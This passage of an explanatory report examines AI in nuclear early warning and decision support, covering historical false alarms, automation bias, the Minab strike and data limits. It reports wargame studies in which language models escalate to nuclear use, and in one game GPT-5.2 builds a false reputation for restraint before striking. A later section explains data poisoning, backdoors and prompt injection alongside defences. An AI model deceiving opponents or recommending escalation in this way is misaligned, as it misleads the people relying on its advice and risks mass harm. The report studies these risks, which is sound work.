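The Space Force is already combining some of its data processing. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted FORGE, a data-processing system meant to serve both the older infrared satellites and their replacements. Common software is easier to maintain and defend against cyberattack, but agreement between two infrared satellites is weaker evidence if the same program has processed both signals. FORGE's stated purpose covers only infrared satellites, so it does not by itself remove radar's independence.

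In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns more broadly that a small error in one linked model could spread through connected systems and produce much larger consequences elsewhere. Officers might then have false confidence in a picture that seems to rest on many sources. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, so the objection is mainly to unexamined connections.

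### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles.

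Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars. These were working normally and had detected no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters had taken off by then, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

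The exact cause of the failure is uncertain. Forden and colleagues give the familiar explanation that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. In response, NORAD tightened its safeguards on testing and began work on a separate test facility.

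The 1980 alarms came from a different fault. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May and early June, a small computer that prepared these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that on 3 June Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Its bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

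Officers suspected an error from the beginning. The sensors had detected nothing, the command posts had different numbers on their screens, and the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack. Even so, they took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference. Engineers then installed software to catch the error, but it failed to stop another false alarm on 6 June. NORAD finally switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which removed the common cause.

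NORAD's own screens had looked normal throughout because their data arrived by another route. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. NORAD added one, introduced programs that traced each message from start to finish, and changed the format of the test messages. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

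Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the episode had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the computer's error and stopped any irrevocable action. Auditors at the GAO later told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments partly concern different things, since starting bomber engines is a reaction to an attack that did not exist but falls far short of launching missiles.

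On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported a launch from an American missile field, then four more. Forden and colleagues attribute the signals to sunlight reflected from high clouds. To prevent false alarms, Soviet designers had positioned their satellites to view the missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced reflected sunlight. That night, however, the angle brought the satellite into line with the sun and the clouds, and the clouds acted like mirrors.

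Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking the satellite warnings, reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. This was a sensible use of context, but the same reasoning might have misled an officer facing a small strike against command centres. Petrov was also not the last safeguard, because several higher command posts would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces at the time probably would not have launched before nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

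The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in another orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of such reflections. The backup used the same type of sensor, so a fault in infrared processing could still have affected both satellites.

### Whether better filtering would prevent such errors

There is a good case for better filters. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks, so the workload will grow as satellites improve. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead staff to ignore a real one. Filtering out obvious errors would let officers spend their few minutes on the tracks that deserve attention. A program that quickly identified a broken sensor could also shorten an alert.

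The Cold War cases support only part of this argument. In 1979 the false data entered the system after the sensors, so a filter on the satellite signals would not have caught it. A classifier examining the display might well have accepted the scenario, because it was designed to resemble a Soviet attack. The 1980 fault occurred even later in the process, in the equipment that sent out finished messages. NORAD's remedy included a cyclic redundancy check, a standard method that requires no machine learning. The sender calculates a short code from each message and the receiver calculates it again. If a digit has changed on the way, the codes do not match.

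A better filter could have helped in 1983 only if it had handled the rare reflection correctly. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the satellites became operational a year earlier. If so, a model trained on that year's data would have had no example of it, and the scarcity of real attack data makes this problem worse. After the event, engineers could add the reflection to their filters. Machine learning is well suited to preventing repeats of a known type of false alarm, but much less reliable at preventing types missing from its training data.

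How much time AI would save is also uncertain. In 1979 and 1980, officers quickly recognised that the data looked wrong. Most of the delay on 3 June 1980 came from tracing the false numbers to their source and making sure every command post agreed. A diagnostic tool that traced a warning back to its source might have saved more time than a better missile classifier.

A warning system with a good filter would still need a second sensor. In the earlier example, cutting false alarms by 80% raises the probability that a single alarm signals a real attack from 1% to about 5%. Independent confirmation raises it to 99%. The National Security Archive reports that in late 1979 Odom objected to including a rapid-launch option in the American war plan because warning systems were "just not good enough". Better filters would weaken that objection, and so might encourage leaders to rely more on launch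 on warning.

The safest use of machine learning would keep separate models for infrared and radar, trained on different data, and let officers see the raw data from both sensors. Officers used such direct access to discover the errors of 1979 and 1980. They would also have to stay practised at reading the raw data, because if software sorts thousands of tracks a month and they rarely examine the originals, they may lose the skill to recognise when the software has reported a false attack as real.

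## AI advice to commanders and leaders

After a correct warning, leaders must still judge what an opponent intends and how to respond. Developers are building decision-support tools to help with these judgments, many of them based on large language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at U.S. European Command who feeds a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. American officials have announced no such tool for a president's nuclear decisions, so the evidence on how one might perform comes from simulated crises, laboratory experiments and mistakes in conventional operations.

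### From reports to ranked options

A tool of this kind works through several steps, and a mistake in one affects everything after it.

| Step | What the software produces | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A small set of reports that seem relevant | Search the full collection for reports it left out |
| Summary | A page or two of text | Compare each statement with the report behind it |
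| Estimate of intent | A likely explanation of the opponent's behaviour | Look for evidence that fits other explanations |
| Options | Several possible responses | Add responses that it missed |
| Ranking | An order of preference | Change the assumptions and see whether the order changes |

Selection is the hardest step to check, yet one missing report can reverse the final recommendation, just as an error in the data can.

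Suppose a rival moves its mobile missiles out of their bases. The tool puts the chance that the rival is preparing an attack at 30%, and otherwise assumes an exercise. It then compares dispersing the bombers with waiting. On an invented scale of harm, dispersing costs 10 points in an exercise, because it alarms the rival, and 20 in an attack. Waiting costs nothing in an exercise and 60 in an attack. The expected harm is:

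Disperse: (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 20) = 13

Wait: (0.7 × 0) + (0.3 × 60) = 18

The tool recommends dispersal. But suppose it left out a report that the rival holds the same exercise every spring, and including that report would have lowered the estimated chance of an attack to 15%. The expected loss would then be 11.5 for dispersing and 9 for waiting, so waiting would be the better option. Dispersing has the lower expected loss only when the chance of an attack is above 20%.

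An officer who knew about that 20% threshold could focus on whether the real chance was above or below it. But a language model usually writes its ranking without doing this arithmetic, so there may be no threshold to examine. It can also write a fluent justification for either ranking.

A president who approves the top option keeps a human in the loop, but the approval comes after all five steps, and a one-minute briefing leaves no time to recheck them.

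### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what language models choose when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. It picked its action from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population. Both models moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

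The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. When a model plays against itself, the game counts as two appearances.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

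Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but this is best read as an upper limit. The count appears to include every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats of a larger strike. Payne's university, King's College London, describes the 95% as threats in its press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

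All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and several tactical strikes, respectively, but a rule that randomly escalated some nuclear actions to imitate accidents turned both choices into all-out war.

No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

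Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than that of the other models. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost every contest with another model. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of its contests. In one of these games, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below nuclear use. GPT-5.2 then launched several nuclear strikes on turn 19.

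The deadline may not explain all of this change, because Payne used different scenarios for the timed and untimed games. In one timed scenario, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their government. The scoring rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, a large enough gain won the game, and civilian deaths did not count in the result.

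The finding still matters for nuclear advice because a decision to launch on warning must be made within minutes. Staff who had tested a model only in unhurried exercises might not know how it would behave under such a short deadline.

An earlier study also found escalation, but much less nuclear use. In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated at the start, sometimes in sudden jumps, and none de-escalated significantly by the end.

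Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. Unlike the other four models, GPT-4-Base had not been trained with human ratings to follow instructions and avoid harm. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later said, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

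The two studies have no model in common, and newer models are now available. Their percentages describe the model versions tested, so they are a poor guide to what a tool bought today would recommend.

### How much depends on the game

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

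This study and Payne's both tested GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested it, along with eight other models, and it launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs. In Touchent's game, the opponent had no nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons therefore ranged from almost never to almost always, depending on the rules and what counted as winning.

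League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the goals given to AI players in a wargame cause much of the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes their game, a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The AI players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which could be another reason their results differ from Payne's.

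If League and Dawson are right, the instructions staff give a decision-support tool could matter as much as the choice of model. Asking for ways to "prevail" might produce more dangerous options than asking for ways to end the crisis, even if the tool is given the same intelligence reports.

Smaller changes, such as the language a model reasons in or the country it advises, can also affect its choices. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same English prompt about a game it was already winning, but told it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. But a tool with the same tendency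 could overestimate the chance that North Korea is preparing a nuclear threat, which would distort how it ranks American responses.

Repeating a question can also change the answer. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would get an answer with a confident explanation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

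### Comparing models with people

A model's escalation in a wargame is a stronger argument against using it if people would have shown more restraint in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison with experts. In the study, 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, which had no nuclear options.

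GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose each action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. By this measure, the more capable models were less like the experts. The models could be more aggressive than people, but not on every action. All three were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless attacked, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon to select targets.

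The models were especially poor at imitating disagreement. When they wrote out a team's discussion, the players got along with what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's decisions.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but compared them with students. In the first round of four simulated crises, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Three of the crises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so the second-round agreement was hardly better than the roughly 17% to 33% expected from random picks.

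Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so people as well as AI can escalate as a crisis continues. The study cannot show whose choices were better.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and they list collecting answers from experts as future research. Until someone compares recent models with experts, it will be hard to say whether a model that threatens nuclear force in a fifth of its answers is more reckless than the officers it would advise.

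### What a simulation can show

Simulations are useful for finding weaknesses in AI advice. A single game in which a previously restrained model turns to nuclear strikes near a deadline shows that earlier restraint does not guarantee later restraint. Repeated runs can also show how often the advice changes when the wording changes.

Wargames played by AI models cannot show how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to check the results against, and League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times only measures that model's bias more precisely. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

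In most of these simulations, the model also makes the decisions. A real adviser's influence depends on whether anyone follows the advice, and a president might immediately reject a reckless recommendation. A recommendation that looks reasonable but rests on a mistake may be more dangerous. Measuring that risk requires experiments on people as well as models.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured it with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about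 65% of the time, even though other instruments, which they knew were reliable, showed that it was wrong.

The students with the aid made two kinds of mistake that matter for nuclear advice. They overlooked things the aid did not flag, as an officer might overlook a report missing from a summary. They also followed bad instructions despite having better evidence in front of them. But students in a laboratory have little training and face no real consequences, so the percentages may not apply to nuclear officers.

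In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that taught officers what a new tool can do but not how it fails could therefore make them overconfident in it.

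During combat in March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence system had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what the system had classified as an incoming missile. They accepted the classification and shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both airmen.

The USS Vincennes, which writers on automation often cite as another example, is a more complicated case. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced combat system that tracked aircraft and displayed information about them.

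The official American investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The investigation suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

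In this case the crew expected an attack and misread correct information to fit that expectation, rather than trusting the machine too much. The display made the mistake easier because it showed altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare readings over time to see whether the aircraft was climbing. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's takeoff and the missile launch, roughly the time a president would have to deliberate in Blair's timeline.

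### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence produced by AI nearly led the American military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises CNN's report, which relied on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) places the incident during the war with Iran.

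Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review found the mistake. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

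The incident closely follows the steps of a decision-support tool, although it did not involve American nuclear forces and the public account relies on anonymous sources. The error arose when the software interpreted the evidence, and the finished report then made it look like ordinary intelligence. People remained responsible for every decision, but the mistake still reached the forces preparing the operation.

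A human check worked, but it came late. Commanders could still call off the boarding with aircraft already in the air, whereas they could not have called back a missile in flight.

### The case for AI advice

Supporters of AI advice argue that unaided people also make terrible decisions in a crisis. Leaders become frightened or tired and may have poor information. Rivera and colleagues list the common arguments that language models can process more information than people, work faster and make fewer decisions based on emotion. The crew of the Vincennes would have benefited from software that plotted the airliner's altitude and warned them that their reports contradicted the data.

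That example supports using a tool for a narrow task. A program can compare a spoken report of a descent with a recorded climb, and the crew can verify the result by looking at the numbers. An estimate of whether a foreign leader is bluffing is much harder to verify. A calmer adviser is also not necessarily more cautious. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

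AI might also help counter groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way a close-knit group can stop questioning its own plan. A model has no career to protect, so it could raise objections that junior officers may hesitate to put to a commander. Staff could tell it to argue against the favoured option or to explain an opponent's actions without assuming hostile intent. However, Lamparth and colleagues' simulated discussions were artificially harmonious, which suggests that models do not produce serious disagreement by default. Advisers who all consult the same model may also agree with one another more than before.

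Elbaum and Panter offer the most direct evidence that better instructions can reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. A prompt to consider de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

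The experiment shows that escalation is adjustable, at least in one small model. It does not show that the model's advice was good, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommended surrender would also score low on escalation. If fewer than fifty extra words can make a model more cautious, a careless or aggressive instruction might make it less cautious.

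Some of the known weaknesses have practical remedies. A tool could run each question several times and show officers all the answers, since disagreement between them would suggest that the advice may be unreliable. Commanders could also write down their own judgement before seeing the tool's advice, making it easier to notice when they changed their minds only because of the machine. Both remedies take time, so they suit planning much better than the minutes after a missile warning.

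AI can also play the opponent in training. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team in an Arctic crisis, and NSI found that the AI could put sustained pressure on their decisions. Staff who train this way can question the model's assumptions afterwards and replay the crisis with different ones.

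## What limits the data these tools can use

Most of the newer tools learn from examples, but there are very few examples of the events that matter most. American aircraft dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan in 1945, before missile warning systems existed, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Developers therefore have no recording of how a nuclear missile attack looks to satellites and radars, or of how leaders behave during one. They have other data, but much of it is secret, scattered or out of date, and an opponent may have tampered with some of it.

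### No nuclear attacks to learn from

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains that machine learning requires large amounts of data. For example, developers train image classifiers on millions of pictures, according to the Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*. Mishra and Reiner note that armed forces have much less data of their own to train on than commercial developers do. SIPRI (2024), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, lists the lack of good data among the obstacles to using AI in nuclear forces.

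Developers also need examples to prove that a finished program works. To show with 95% confidence that a warning program misses fewer than one missile in 1,000, a government would need it to detect about 3,000 real missiles in a row. A program that missed exactly one in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of passing that test (0.999^3,000 is about 0.05). At the five or six real missile events a month in the Space Force's figures, collecting 3,000 would take about 45 years. Even then, the result would apply only to missiles like those in the sample.

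Developers fill the gap with tests, exercises and simulations. Test launches give real sensor readings, but they usually involve one or a few missiles, while a nuclear attack could involve hundreds at once, along with jamming or cyberattacks on the sensors. Exercises record how forces move and how staff communicate, but everyone involved knows the danger is not real. Simulations can cover thousands of attacks that have never happened. They are fairly reliable for a rocket's heat and path, which engineers can check against test launches, but much less reliable for how a frightened leader would decide.

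Simulated crises like Payne's could also help AI companies retrain their models, as a War on the Rocks discussion of the study notes. But retraining might improve a model's performance in the simulations without improving the advice it gives.

Someone must also decide how common to make the simulated attacks. A program trained only on the historical record could learn to answer "no attack" every time and always be right. Suppose developers add enough simulated attacks to make up half the examples. The program will then treat attacks as if they were that common in the real world. Engineers can correct for this:

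Corrected odds = program's odds × (real odds of an attack ÷ odds in the training data)

If the program reports a 99% chance of attack, it has raised the odds from 1 to 1, as in its training data, to 99 to 1. If the real chance beforehand was one in a million, the corrected chance is only about one in 10,000. If it was one in a thousand, as leaders might believe in a severe crisis, the corrected chance is about 9%. The correction is easy to calculate, but it depends on a starting chance that nobody can measure. An officer who sees only "99%" on a screen cannot tell what starting chance the developers assumed.

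### When reality differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between a program's training data and the conditions in which it is used. A program learns whatever pattern separates its training examples, which may not be the one its engineers intended. For example, if most of its pictures of missile launchers show them on dry ground, it may rely on the contrast between vehicle and soil and miss launchers in snow, where that contrast disappears. The French Senate report *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026) warns that the causes of such errors are not always immediately clear.

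Air Force Times reports that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions, which presumably hinder people too. Engineers have changed the software since, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today. Still, a program that loses half its accuracy in bad conditions would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis, when conditions might be unlike anything in its data.

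In Breaking Defense (2025), Scharre called a nuclear crisis "exactly the kind of situation" in which AI would fail catastrophically, because people can adapt to new conditions and AI cannot. This is a fair description of a narrow program that sorts radar tracks, but it is too broad for today's general-purpose models, which can solve problems unlike any in their training data. Their weakness here is that officers cannot easily verify their estimates of an enemy's intentions. The lack of nuclear wars to study also limits human analysts.

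Engineers can partly work around the shortage of data by training a program only on normal activity and having it flag anything unusual, as network defenders do. This works less well for predicting an attack, because in a crisis both sides may disperse forces, cancel leave and change their radio traffic, and the program would flag almost everything. It would have no examples to help it tell precautions from preparations to strike.

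### Secrecy and separate networks

Armed forces often fail to keep the data they produce. Witnesses told Le Gleut and colleagues that the military still too often treats data as a by-product of operations. Drone pilots in training, for instance, generate flight records and images every day, but units often erase this data once the training no longer requires it.

Classified data is even harder to collect. France's military AI agency, AMIAD, told the senators that it relies largely on manual procedures. Unless the data is openly available, staff often transfer it on physical media and sometimes travel to collect it. The senators were describing the French armed forces in general, but nuclear units are unlikely to have looser rules. Manual collection can also leave the data outdated or unrepresentative. If a team visits each base twice a year, its model may be six months behind events, and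 the bases that are easiest to visit may supply most of the examples.

France's ASGARD supercomputer, delivered in September 2025, can train, test and run models on classified data up to the level "Secret Spécial France", though someone still has to supply the data. The words "Spécial France" mark information that France does not share with foreigners. The most sensitive facts about the French deterrent are presumably classified at a higher level, Très Secret, so ASGARD's stated limit would exclude them.

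The United States has a separate legal regime for nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons counts as Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has stamped it secret. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name and mainly covers the weapons' military use, such as stockpile numbers and storage locations. Unlike many other American secrets, neither category is declassified automatically after 25 years. Access requires the right clearance and a work-related need to know, so a data scientist cleared for other secret projects may not be allowed to see the records needed for a nuclear model.

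Moving data between classification levels also causes delays. The military separates networks by classification level and connects them through gateways, called cross-domain solutions, that check each transfer against set rules. A file moved to a more secret network could carry malicious software. Transfers to a less secret network usually require stricter checks, often by a person, because they could leak secrets.

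A trained model is difficult to move to a less classified network because it can retain parts of its training data. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even a model of how warheads age, which it considers a lower-risk use of AI, could leak technical data about nuclear weapons. The cautious solution is to protect a model at the level of the most sensitive data it learned from. Mechanics without access to a secret network then could not use a maintenance model trained on both unclassified repair logs and secret readiness figures.

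Combining records can also create secrets that the individual records do not contain. The repair histories of the whole missile force could reveal how many missiles cannot launch, even though one missile's history may reveal little. The Air Force may face this problem if it combines data from the roughly 60 systems that hold Minuteman III maintenance records.

Separate networks limit what an intruder can steal or corrupt, but they also keep apart facts that analysts need to see together. Mishra and Reiner describe NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. This data used to be held in separate systems, and combining it has helped operators assess threats faster.

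### Outdated target data and the Minab school strike

A strike on an Iranian school in 2026 shows the danger of leaving important information in a separate system. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

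The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the building and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the war, the school had its own website, but American records still listed the site as a military facility.

An American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

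The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old database and its replacement. Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry blamed the agency's outdated target coding. The reports on Minab concern only conventional targeting, but STRATCOM also relies on the agency's data, so nuclear planners could receive outdated information too. Records of mobile missiles would be even harder to keep current, since a launcher's recorded position can be wrong within hours.

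Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the people behind the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

According to EconoTimes, a later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to software. Maven had recommended the site as a target, and some staff at U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

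These accounts are partly compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven may then have passed it on quickly, in a form that staff trusted. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of late October 2026, so how much AI contributed remains unsettled.

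Better ranking software would not have corrected the label. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If, hypothetically, 1% of the entries behind such a list were out of date, about ten targets would be wrong however well the software ranked them. Reviewers would also have less time than before to find them.

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. Old errors therefore remain until a person fixes them, but a software mistake or a false report planted by an enemy cannot become an official record without review.

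### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning means putting false examples into training data to change how a program behaves. It can make the program less accurate in general or create a backdoor, a hidden fault that has no effect until a particular trigger appears. A poisoned classifier might recognise every aircraft correctly except those with a certain marking. Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If none of 100,000 test images contains the marking, the poisoned program can score as well as a clean one.

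The Federation of American Scientists notes that attackers can also create a backdoor by tampering with a program's code. Once a tool is in use, they can try prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model will read), or they can slightly alter an image or signal so that the program misreads it.

A nuclear command that guarded its own data could still acquire a backdoor from a supplier. Developers often start with a ready-made model, add public code and pay contractors to label images, and a fault from any of these sources may survive later training on military data. Le Gleut and colleagues conclude that armed forces cannot rule out backdoors in some models unless they fully control how those models are developed and supplied.

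An opponent can influence the training data without breaking into any system, because much of what a country knows about an opponent's forces comes from watching their tests and exercises. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. A program trained on the earlier exercises could have made the same mistake.

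As a first defence, developers can record the source of every dataset, restrict who may change it and keep a separate test set that suppliers never see. In Vie publique's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, France's defence ethics committee recommends training and testing military models on data that the armed forces control, and accepting the cost. It also wants personnel to learn to recognise when an AI tool's output is degraded or polluted, and to keep the skills to work without the tool.

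Engineers must also choose whether a model keeps learning after it enters service. Continued learning keeps the model current but lets an enemy try to poison it through new data. Freezing the model removes that risk, but its knowledge gradually becomes outdated. A frozen model with scheduled updates, each tested before use, seems the safer choice for nuclear work, though a new type of missile might appear between updates.

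Another defence is red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists recommends attacking the operators' side of the system as well as the software, and testing how people use these tools when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. AMIAD's risk assessment unit, SANGRIA, likewise examines the whole system, including how people can take back control. Red teams can find weaknesses to known kinds of attack, but they cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, so operators need another way to do the model's work if they have to switch it off.

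### Nuclear tasks with enough good data

The supply of data varies more between nuclear tasks than a general warning about scarcity suggests.

| Task | Main data | Fit with real use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment faults | Repair records and sensor readings | Good, but old equipment can fail in new ways |
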